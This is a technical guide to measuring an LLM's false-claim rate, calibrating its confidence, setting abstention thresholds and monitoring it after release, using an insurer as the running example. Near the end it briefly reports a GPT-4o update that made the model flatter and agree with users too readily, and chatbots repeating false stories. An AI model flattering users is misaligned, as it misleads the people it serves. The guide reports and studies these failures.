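Token probabilities add no cost or delay, because the model computes them anyway, but they aren't always available. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in January 2026, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that GPT-5.1 and 5.2 returned them only with reasoning switched off, and not when the answer had to follow a fixed format. A user on Google's forum wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had. These are users' reports about models that already have successors, so the insurer should try a request on the exact model and settings it plans to deploy.

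Where token probabilities are available, they can rank answers well, but this depends on the prompt used to measure them. Kim and Kang took answers to four sets of questions and measured each answer's token probability after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.757 with the prompt that had produced the answer and 0.568 with a bare version of the question. The average AUROC for the models' stated confidence was 0.702.

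Token probabilities can have a high AUROC and still overstate accuracy. When token confidence was measured in the prompt that produced the answers, its average was above accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models put nearly all the probability on a single token in its tests of scientific questions, and argues that no adjustment can recover useful confidence from such extreme probabilities.

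*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid that avoids some of the crowding on round numbers. The model starts to write its confidence as "0.", and the tester reads the probability P(d) of each digit d that could come next. The confidence is then

Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summed over the ten digits

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and the digit 7 a probability of 40%, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. It would probably have written a number above 0.9 if asked for one.

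### Agreement among repeated answers

A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers vary. For a disputed insurance claim, where the verdict is "covered" or "not covered", the insurer can run the model ten times and use the share of runs that agree with the verdict as a measure of the model's confidence. Agreement is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

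Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the method:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with its usual randomness. They used ten answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller program trained to detect implication decides this.
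3. Work out how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

−Σ P(C) × ln P(C)

Suppose seven of ten answers say that a burst pipe is covered, two say it isn't, and one says it is covered only if somebody was living in the house. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, turn the entropy into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.65 here. The insurer would have to find out from its own data how often answers with that score are right, because a score of 0.65 doesn't mean a 65% chance of being right.

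This version of the method needs no token probabilities and did about as well as a version that uses them. Farquhar and colleagues tested the version with token probabilities on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for a method in which the model judged whether its own answer was true. Grouping can mistakenly separate answers that agree, however. In one example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so treated the model as unsure of a date it had right. The insurer would see the same error with "covered" and "covered up to $10,000".

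Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the insurer's system holds last year's policy wording, all ten answers may give the same wrong figure, with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that their method doesn't help with such errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separated wrong answers that persist when a question is reworded from ones that come and go, and found the persistent ones substantially harder to detect from a model's uncertainty. (It calls the persistent ones "confabulations", which is what Farquhar and colleagues call the other kind.)

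### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | Text only | A few tokens | Few distinct values, and the request may affect the answer |
| Number asked for afterwards | Text only | A second request | Few distinct values |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | Often unavailable, and sensitive to the prompt |
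| Share of ten answers that agree | Text only | Nine more answers | Misses errors that recur |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | Text only, in its simpler version | Nine more answers and up to 45 comparisons | Misses errors that recur, and may group answers wrongly |

The insurer can't tell from any published comparison which of these methods will work best on its tasks. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 methods on four tasks with three small open models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*. For the same model, the rankings of methods on different tasks were almost unrelated (an average Kendall's τ of 0.09 to 0.13). Most methods were useful for short factual questions but much weaker on answers and summaries that models had written from documents, which is the closest of the four tasks to the insurer's.

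For one model on those documents, response length predicted unsupported claims better than any of the 46 methods did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the best method. Length was predictive because longer responses have more room for error. Among responses of similar length, it predicted almost nothing. If the insurer tests a sophisticated method on its summaries, it should check that the method predicts unsupported claims better than word count does.

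Bouchard and Chauhan compared methods on six sets of questions and also found that the best one varied. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28% of a set of real Google searches correctly, but 63% of its answers that scored at least 0.6 on the best agreement method were correct. Having a model judge the answers was less useful. On one set of arithmetic problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. Both this study and the one by Agnimo and colleagues used models that are now very old, and a current judge would surely do better at arithmetic, but their advice to test several methods on your own graded answers doesn't depend on which models they used.

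The insurer can start with the model's stated confidence, then generate ten answers for each of about 100 disputed claims to check whether agreement among the answers separates right verdicts from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. If it doesn't, the insurer has no reason to pay for ten answers to every dispute after release.

### Why the wording has to stay the same

Kim and Kang found that a confidence figure can depend heavily on the prompt. They kept each answer and its label fixed and changed only the text before the answer. Average token confidence was 14.9% when the answer followed the bare question and 73.2% when it followed the prompt that produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text also changed whether stated or token confidence had the better AUROC. A correction they fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to the other.

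The effect may be smaller for coverage verdicts. When Kim and Kang had the models choose a letter from a list of options, four of the five models showed little change. Stated confidence also seems less fragile than token probabilities. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini reported similar confidence across four differently worded prompts. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, rewording the request for confidence had a somewhat larger effect than rewording the question itself (0.913 against 0.986 on the paper's robustness score).

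Still, keeping the wording fixed takes no extra effort, so the insurer should finish the prompt first, including the confidence scale and where the prompt asks for confidence, and then measure calibration with exactly that text. If customers will get answers from a prompt that never mentions confidence, the test should ask for confidence in a separate request. If someone later changes "How sure are you?" to "Give a probability from 0 to 100", the old calibration results no longer apply.

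### A worked example for disputed claims

Suppose the insurer has 500 disputed claims with settled outcomes, and the model states one of three levels of confidence with each verdict.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right | 95% interval for share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 258 | 86% | +9 points | 82% to 90% |
| 80% | 120 | 84 | 70% | +10 points | 61% to 78% |
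| 60% | 80 | 44 | 55% | +5 points | 44% to 65% |
| All | 500 | 386 | 77.2% | +8.6 points | 73% to 81% |

The model's average confidence is 85.8% and its accuracy is 77.2%, so it is overconfident by 8.6 points. With 500 verdicts, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 5 to 12 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.24 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.086. It equals the overconfidence because the model is overconfident at every confidence level, so no underconfidence offsets the overconfidence in the average.

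The first row matters most. When the model gives a verdict with 95% confidence, it is wrong 14% of the time rather than 5%. If the insurer settled 1,000 disputes relying on that 95%, it would expect 50 mistakes and get about 140. A test with fewer than 500 cases could also reveal this. With only 36 verdicts at 95% confidence, 31 of them right, the interval for the model's accuracy would run from 71% to 94%, which already excludes 95%.

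The Brier score is 0.170, only slightly better than the 0.176 the model would have scored by stating 77.2% confidence every time. The AUROC is 0.67, against 0.5 for chance. The third row is inconclusive, because a true share of 60% is well inside its interval.

### How calibration figures can mislead

ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 verdicts at 80% confidence and on 75 of 100 at 85%. If the tester puts each confidence level in its own group, each group is off by 10 points, so the ECE is 10 points. Testers often use ten groups of equal width, which would put all 200 verdicts in the group from 80% to 90%. That group's average confidence and accuracy are both 82.5%, so the ECE is zero.

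When a model states only a few different confidence numbers, it is simplest to make each number its own group, as in the table. Dai and Wang warn that with wider groups, most of the groups are nearly empty, and a small change in their boundaries can move many answers at once. The problem isn't always serious. When Kim and Kang tried other ways to estimate calibration error, the gap between stated and token confidence changed by at most 2.7 points on average, whereas changing the prompt moved it by 28.7 points.

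ECE is also too high, on average, in small samples. It adds up absolute differences, so chance variation in either direction counts as error. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 95%, 80% and 60% in the same proportions as in the table, its measured ECE would average about 2 points with 500 verdicts and more than 6 with 50. An insurer that tested 50 disputes and found an ECE of 6 points would therefore have no evidence of miscalibration. The overconfidence figure and the Brier score don't have this bias, so the insurer should report all three.

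Pooling task types can hide errors that matter. Suppose we add 900 easy policy questions to the 500 disputes, and the model answers all 900 with 95% confidence and gets 891 right. Combined with the 300 dispute answers it gave at 95%, it has got 1,149 of 1,200 right, or 95.8%. The pooled figures would suggest that a stated 95% is trustworthy, though on disputes the model's 95% answers are wrong nearly three times as often as that confidence implies.

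Assigning 77% confidence to every verdict would bring the ECE close to zero on these disputes, just as subtracting 10 points did for model A. A low ECE is useful only if the AUROC is also well above 0.5.

### Recalibration

The insurer can correct the model's confidence figures without changing the model. The simplest method is a lookup table that replaces 95% with 86%, 80% with 70%, and 60% with 55% before staff see the figures.

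If the model uses many different numbers, some will have too few verdicts to support their own entry. Isotonic regression handles this by fitting a step-shaped curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. Temperature scaling needs even less data because it fits only one number, T. It divides the log-odds of the stated confidence p by T to get the corrected confidence p′:

ln( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = (1/T) × ln( p / (1 − p) )

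For the disputes, a T of 1.6 turns 95%, 80% and 60% into 86%, 70% and 56%, almost exactly the observed shares. But temperature scaling can't correct a stated 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. For a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 100% for two-thirds of its answers, the insurer would need a lookup table or isotonic regression.

The lookup table would have an ECE of exactly zero on the 500 disputes it came from, whether or not it works on new ones, so the insurer has to test it on verdicts that were not used to fit it. Kumaran and colleagues fitted T on 1,000 questions and ran their experiments on another 1,000. The insurer could fit the table on 250 disputes and test it on the other 250. With fewer cases, it could split them into five parts, fit on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Bouchard and Chauhan did this when they tuned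 a weighted average of several confidence scores. Related disputes belong in the same part, as with the tuning and test sets.

On the 250 test disputes, overconfidence should fall from around 8.6 points to within about 5 points of zero. The Brier score is a poor guide here because perfect recalibration would lower it only from 0.170 to 0.162, a difference slightly smaller than its margin of error with 250 verdicts.

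Recalibration makes the stated confidence match the model's accuracy, but it doesn't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The 42 wrong verdicts originally given at 95% confidence are still mixed in with 258 right ones, and all 300 are now labelled 86%. But the insurer can use the corrected figures to set its rules for accepting verdicts.

It needs a separate correction for each task type. If it applied the table for disputes to the 900 policy questions above, it would mark answers that are right 99% of the time as 86% likely to be right, and might send them to clerks for no reason. Qwen2.5-7B is an extreme case of the same problem. Its stated confidence needed almost no correction on school science but a drastic one on common misconceptions. Even training a model to state its confidence better doesn't remove the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, such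 training lowered ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on the kinds of question used in training. On other kinds, ECE fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is about as high as it was on the familiar kinds before training.

Each new model version also needs its own correction. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, it was right about four times in five, or a little better, and the same was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 100. The next version of either model may be right more or less often at the same confidence. When the supplier replaces the model, the insurer should rerun the same disputes and refit the table before staff rely on the new figures.

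### Confidence in long responses

A single confidence figure for a whole summary is hard to interpret. For a summary with 30 claims, 90% could mean a 90% chance that every claim is right, or that about 27 of the claims are right. A tester who asks for a single figure therefore has to define what it refers to. Even with a definition, a claims handler can't use the figure to work out which sentence to check.

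The alternative is to give each claim its own confidence score. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 factual claims in short biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which that claim could be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy of the answers. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes a lot of computation. With two questions per claim, a 30-claim summary would need 180 extra answers.

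*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) avoids writing questions by generating the whole response 25 times and checking whether each new response supports, contradicts or doesn't mention the claim. With summaries, though, a response may leave out the date of the storm simply because it summarised something else. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes a third approach and trains the model to list its claims with a confidence figure for each. A buyer who can't train the model can't use this approach.

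Researchers still don't know how well any such figures identify false claims, partly because the labels are unreliable. In most studies, a judge splits the response into claims and decides which are false. If the judge tends to make mistakes on the same claims that the model is unsure about, the AUROC can be too high or too low. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with exactly one right long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so that a program can check every element. The paper tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

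The models' confidence often failed to separate right elements from wrong ones, though it was more informative about whole lines. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking right elements above wrong ones. Once part of an answer was wrong, later parts were more likely to be wrong too. This depended more on how much of the answer so far was right than on whether the part immediately before was right. A method that scores each claim on its own would miss that connection. These results are for matrices rather than claim files, and the sentences in a summary usually depend on each other less than the steps of a calculation do.

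Amit and colleagues also distinguish between calculating AUROC on claims pooled from many outputs and calculating it within each output. Suppose the model gives high confidence to every claim in its summaries of thin files and low confidence to every claim in its summaries of thick files, where it makes more errors. If the insurer pools the claims from 100 summaries, the AUROC will look good, because right claims from thin files rank above wrong claims from thick ones. But a handler with one thick file would see 30 claims with equally low confidence. The insurer should calculate the AUROC within each summary that contains both right and wrong claims, then average the results. If the average is close to 0.5, the confidence figures can help decide which summaries need a second look, but the handler will have to check the claims against the file.

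## Deciding whether the measured rate is low enough for release

The insurer now has a false-claim rate for each task type and has tested the model's confidence figures. People who reject average error rates as a target argue that a company can't decide whether to release a model from the rate alone, because it leaves out how much harm an error does and what the company loses when the model declines to answer.

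### What errors and abstentions cost

Take two candidates that each receive the same 1,000 requests:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 800 | 40 | 160 |

B makes false claims on 4% of all requests and A on 10%, but A gives more right answers. If a decline does 1 unit of harm and an error does c units, the total harm per 1,000 requests is 100c for A and 40c + 160 for B. B is therefore better if an error is more than 160/60, or about 2.7, times as harmful as a decline.

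In practice, the clerks who handle declined requests also make mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 10% of the cases sent to them wrong. At that rate, clerks would get 16 of B's 160 declined requests wrong, leaving B with 44 fewer errors than A. B would then be cheaper only if an error cost more than 160/44, or about 3.6, times as much as a review. If clerks got 60 of the 160 wrong, B would lead to as many errors as A, and the money spent on review would be wasted.

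An error costs the insurer $10 on a policy question and $5,000 on a disputed claim. Let a clerk's time cost $8 per policy question and $50 per dispute, and let clerks working without a model get 4% of all requests wrong. If the candidates did equally well on both tasks, 1,000 requests would cost:

| | Policy questions | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Candidate B, with clerks taking the declined requests | $1,840 | $288,000 |
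| Clerks alone | $8,400 | $250,000 |

The cheapest option is to release the candidate with the higher false-claim rate for policy questions and neither candidate for disputes. The objection to using rates without costs is therefore right. Rough cost estimates are enough, because an error costs 1.25 times as much as a review for policy questions and 100 times as much for disputes, and neither ratio is near 3.6.

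But the company can't base the release decision on costs alone either. By the same arithmetic, A would still be cheaper than clerks if it got 800 of the 1,000 policy questions wrong. No insurer would accept that, so the $10 must leave out some costs, such as the regulator's reaction or the harm to a family that wrongly believes it has fire cover. A limit on the false-claim rate protects customers from harm that the company hasn't priced.

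B's rate may also be lower only because it declines to answer more often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that abstention can be compared fairly only at the same answer rate. The insurer can match the rates by withholding A's 160 least confident answers. If 60 of them are wrong, A's results will match B's, and if more than 60 are wrong, A is better. If A's confidence is no better than chance at picking out wrong answers, only about 16 will be wrong.

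### The confidence-target rule

Costs also determine how confident a model should be before it answers. In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and an abstention scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

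which is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call that threshold t. Then L = t / (1 − t), so if an error costs t / (1 − t) times what a right answer gains, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (OpenAI's 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The 2025 paper calls it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. That is a problem for a public test, but a company knows its application and can at least estimate the harm.

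For the insurer, the alternative to answering is a clerk. Write E for the cost of an error, k for the cost of a review and m for the share of reviewed cases that clerks get wrong. Answering costs (1 − p)E on average and a review costs k + mE, so answering is cheaper when

p > 1 − m − k/E

For disputes, this gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 89%. If clerks never made mistakes, the threshold would be 99%.

The rule fails when confidence is miscalibrated. In the worked example of 500 disputes, the model stated 95% confidence in 300 verdicts and was right on 86% of them. With a threshold of 89%, the insurer would accept all 300. Errors would cost an average of $700 per verdict, compared with $550 for sending it to a clerk, so the insurer would lose $45,000 by accepting them. After recalibration, their confidence would be 86%, and all 300 would go to clerks. The interval for that 86% reached 90%, which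 is above the threshold, so accepting them might still be the right decision. If the model were underconfident instead, clerks would waste time on verdicts the insurer could have accepted.

### Telling the model the rule

Models may not abstain often enough even when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

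Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response. When they varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, the models hardly changed how often they answered. They then applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves. On a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score was still negative. Overconfidence probably explains much of that. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated 89% confidence on average and had an ECE of 50 points.

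A model can abstain often without following the threshold it was given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Larger models may do better, but the insurer shouldn't rely on that. It can apply the threshold in its own software, after the model answers and before the customer sees anything.

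### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Letting a system answer only when its confidence passes a threshold is called selective prediction. The insurer may want a threshold that keeps the error rate among the answers it sends below a fixed target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a quick check of whether this is feasible. If the model is wrong on a share μ of all requests and the target is α, the system has to decline at least

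(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even if every request it declines is one it would have got wrong. The model in the worked example was wrong on 22.8% of disputes, so a 10% target would mean declining at least 14%. In fact no threshold would reach 10% there, because even the model's most confident verdicts were wrong 14% of the time.

When the target looks feasible, Kotte's procedure for finding a threshold is as follows:

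1. Take labelled requests that played no part in tuning the system or recalibrating its confidence.
2. List the candidate thresholds in advance, strictest first.
3. For each in turn, count the errors among the answers it would let through, and calculate an upper limit for the true error rate.
4. Stop at the first threshold whose upper limit is above the target, and use the one before it.

Here is how that might go for 1,000 policy questions and a target of 4%:

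| Answer if confidence is at least | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 700 | 17 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 850 | 30 | 3.5% | 4.8% |

The insurer would set the threshold at 90% and send 30% of questions to clerks. The 80% threshold has a measured rate below 4%, but its true rate could easily be higher. The guarantee holds for a long list of thresholds because the insurer stops at the first failure. It could choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tried passed the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

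The method used to calculate the upper limit matters at low rates. The table uses exact binomial limits. The Hoeffding bound, the simplest formula Kotte considers, would add 4.6 percentage points to the measured rate for 700 answers, so no threshold in the table could meet a 4% target even with no errors.

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that usually lets the system answer more often. The procedure above gives a threshold that meets the target for all but a small share of the test sets the insurer might have drawn. Conformal risk control meets the target only on average over those test sets, so the threshold from any one of them may miss it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) explains this difference and suggests the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough labelled cases.

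With n test requests, conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The 80% threshold now passes, at 31/1,001 = 3.1%. But this rate is a share of all requests, including those that go to clerks. The method requires a rate that never falls as the threshold is loosened. The share of all requests meets that requirement because loosening the threshold can only add wrong answers, while the number of requests stays fixed. The error rate among answers can rise or fall, since a looser threshold also lets through more right answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) warns that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for rates that can move either way.

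*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which choosing the loosest threshold that passes on the test data pushes the error rate among answers above its target. The paper's remedy is to start from a threshold already shown to be safe and search only a short way beyond it. To limit the error rate among the answers customers receive, the insurer can simply use the four steps above.

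### What the guarantee covers

Both guarantees apply to the average over requests, so the model could meet a 4% target and still get 20% of questions about flood exclusions wrong. They also depend on the accuracy of the labels. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a related method's guarantee is relative to the reference judgement. If an uncorrected judge supplied the labels, the insurer has controlled the rate at which the judge finds errors, which may differ from the rate at which customers receive them.

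Both guarantees also assume that future requests resemble the test. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's error rate without abstention was above the target. 14 of the 16 transfers missed the target. Moon found that a threshold set on one collection of trivia questions, with a 75% target, let through so many wrong answers on another collection about less popular subjects that never answering would have scored higher. In the opposite direction, the threshold was too cautious. Next month's policy questions will probably resemble the test more closely than these datasets resemble each other, but a new line of insurance needs its own threshold.

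### The release test

The insurer can now set a rule for release. Clerks get 4% of policy questions wrong, so it might require the upper end of the 95% interval for the system's false-claim rate to be below 4%. In the policy test, 12 of 400 ordinary responses contained false claims. The measured rate of 3.0% is under the limit, but the interval reaches 5.2%, so the system fails.

The test was too small to show whether the system is worse than the clerks, since the interval runs from 1.7% to above 4%. With about 1,500 responses and the same measured rate, the upper end would fall just below 4% and the system would pass.

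However, if the true rate is 3%, the system has only about an even chance of passing with 1,500 responses, because about half of all samples will show a higher rate. For an 80% chance, the insurer would need to test about 2,800 responses. If it first reduced the true rate to 2%, for instance by sending more questions to clerks, about 630 would be enough. Improving the system may well be cheaper than checking another 2,000 responses.

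Chatrath and colleagues apply the same kind of rule to an agent and its human reviewers together. The share of cases that the combined system gets right is

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

With GLM-5.2, this came to 76.2% on new cases, just above the 76% target, but the arrangement failed because the lower limit was 72.5%. The researchers had chosen each threshold to beat the target by 5 points on the development cases, in case results were worse on new ones. Across a range of targets, 95% of the arrangements chosen with this margin passed on new cases, compared with 46% without it.

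Some of the arrangements that passed depended heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. The one with GPT-5.6-Luna would pass only if reviewers got at least 89.0% of their cases right, barely below the assumed 90%. With GPT-5.5, 66.1% would have been enough. The insurer should measure how accurately its clerks review the cases the model refers to them, which are likely to be harder than their usual work.

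### Why limits come first, and separately for each task type

The insurer should fix the limit, sample size, labelling rules and type of interval before it sees any results. Otherwise, after a result of 3.0% with an interval up to 5.2%, somebody will suggest raising the limit to 5.5%. The type of interval matters because it changes how many responses are needed. With a one-sided 95% bound, like those in the threshold table, about 1,040 responses would be enough to pass at a measured rate of 3.0%, instead of 1,500. Either type is defensible if the insurer chooses it in advance.

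A team shouldn't keep adding responses to the test until the system passes, because each extra check gives a system whose true error rate is too high another chance to pass by luck. If the system narrowly fails, the team can plan a larger test with new cases.

Each task type needs its own limit, because a system that is wrong on 2% of 900 policy questions and 20% of 100 disputes would pass a pooled limit of 4%. The right limit also depends on each task's costs. For disputes, the insurer could apply the limit only to verdicts it would accept without review, and require the lower end of the interval for their accuracy to exceed the 89% implied by its costs.

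### Many candidates, one test

With 400 responses and a limit of 4%, a system passes if it makes no more than eight errors. One whose true rate is exactly 4% will manage that about 2% of the time. But if the insurer tries ten such systems, or ten prompts for the same system, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%, and with twenty it is about 33%. (Errors that the candidates share would lower these chances somewhat.)

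The insurer needs the fewest responses if it chooses between candidates on the tuning set and puts only the winner through the release test. If it wants to test all ten on the held-back cases, it can divide the permitted chance of a false pass by ten. A candidate with a measured rate of 3.0% would then need about 3,000 responses to pass, rather than 1,500. If the insurer changes the threshold after seeing the results, it needs new held-back cases, just as it does after changing the prompt.

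## Whether the rate measured before release holds in live use

Suppose the insurer's policy system passes its release test with a false-claim rate of 2%. People who trust only live measurement would object that the 2% describes last year's requests and the system as it was on the day of the test. Events since 2025 partly support this objection, because deployed systems have changed and developers' own tests have missed some of the changes. We know much less about how much a false-claim rate usually changes.

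### Four causes of change

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several things that can change after release, including prompts, users, document sources and models. For the insurer, these changes fall under four causes with different remedies.

Customers may send different requests from those tested. In the earlier example, a harder mix of questions alone raised the rate from 4.6% to 8.5%. The insurer can check for this by applying its baseline rates for simple and hard questions to the live mix and comparing the result with the live rate. If the expected rate is 8.5% and the live rate is 8.6%, the mix explains almost all of the rise. If the live rate is 11%, about 2.5 points must come from something else.

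Documents and facts also change. Suppose the excess on a home policy rises from $500 to $750 on 1 July and nobody updates the document store. The answer "$500" was right in June but is now false, though the model and the question are the same. Rerunning the old test wouldn't reveal this, because its reference answer is still $500. If someone updates the store but not the reference answers, the test will count right answers as false.

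The supplier may change the model, or the insurer may change the prompt, the search or the tools. Rerunning the release cases with up-to-date reference answers is the best check for these changes, since the requests stay fixed.

Finally, users change their behaviour as they get used to a model. Customers who get good answers about renewal dates may start asking about flood exclusions, and a clerk who has approved 200 correct verdicts in a row may barely read the next one. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list such changes among the things researchers understand poorly.

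### Documented changes since 2025

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false stories. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated them 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, according to a NewsGuard summary quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

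So in 2024 the chatbots were wrong on 18 of every 69 prompts they answered, or 26%. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, the 2024 figure would have been 26% instead of 18%. The end of refusals could explain about half the rise, and more if the prompts they used to decline were the ones they were most likely to get wrong. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) mentions the chatbots' new access to the web as another likely cause.

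NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate above 28% in January 2026. That test used 11 chatbots and only ten false stories, so the fall from 35% may only mean that those stories were easier to recognise. Chatbots did well on 30 questions about foreign propaganda in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), but this was a different test, so it doesn't extend the trend.

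Other cases are better documented but include no false-claim rate. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the tests before release generally looked good, but none tested for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

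A system can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025. One bug initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and after a routine load-balancing change the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting.

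A bug like this is hard to find by sampling. Suppose it doubled the insurer's false-claim rate from 3% to 6% on affected requests. The overall rate would rise to 3.02% if 0.8% of requests were affected, and to 3.5% if 16% were. A sample of 400 responses couldn't detect either change. But the bug tended to keep sending the same user to the wrong server, so some customers would have faced the 6% rate throughout a conversation.

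Small changes to a prompt can also affect performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Companies that used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) weren't affected.

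Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often suppliers change a model without changing its name in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular supplier) every hour for over four months, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They inferred 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, from sharp shifts in these probabilities. Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

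Monitoring OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years revealed no changes. By the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. No supplier confirmed any of the suspected changes, and the method can't show whether a change made false claims more common. It also works only where the supplier provides token probabilities.

All this is good evidence that a result from before release can go out of date. It doesn't show how often that happens, because companies publish reports only about the months when something went wrong.

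### What NIST found about monitoring

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is mostly a catalogue of what people find difficult about monitoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. (The report counts more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring:

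| Category | What the insurer might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are answers still right as often as at release? |
| Operational | Is the service available, and does it reply promptly? |
| Human factors | Do customers and clerks understand the answers? |
| Security | Can someone trick the system into revealing a customer's record? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow insurance and privacy law? |
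| Large-scale impacts | Do its errors fall mostly on one group of customers? |

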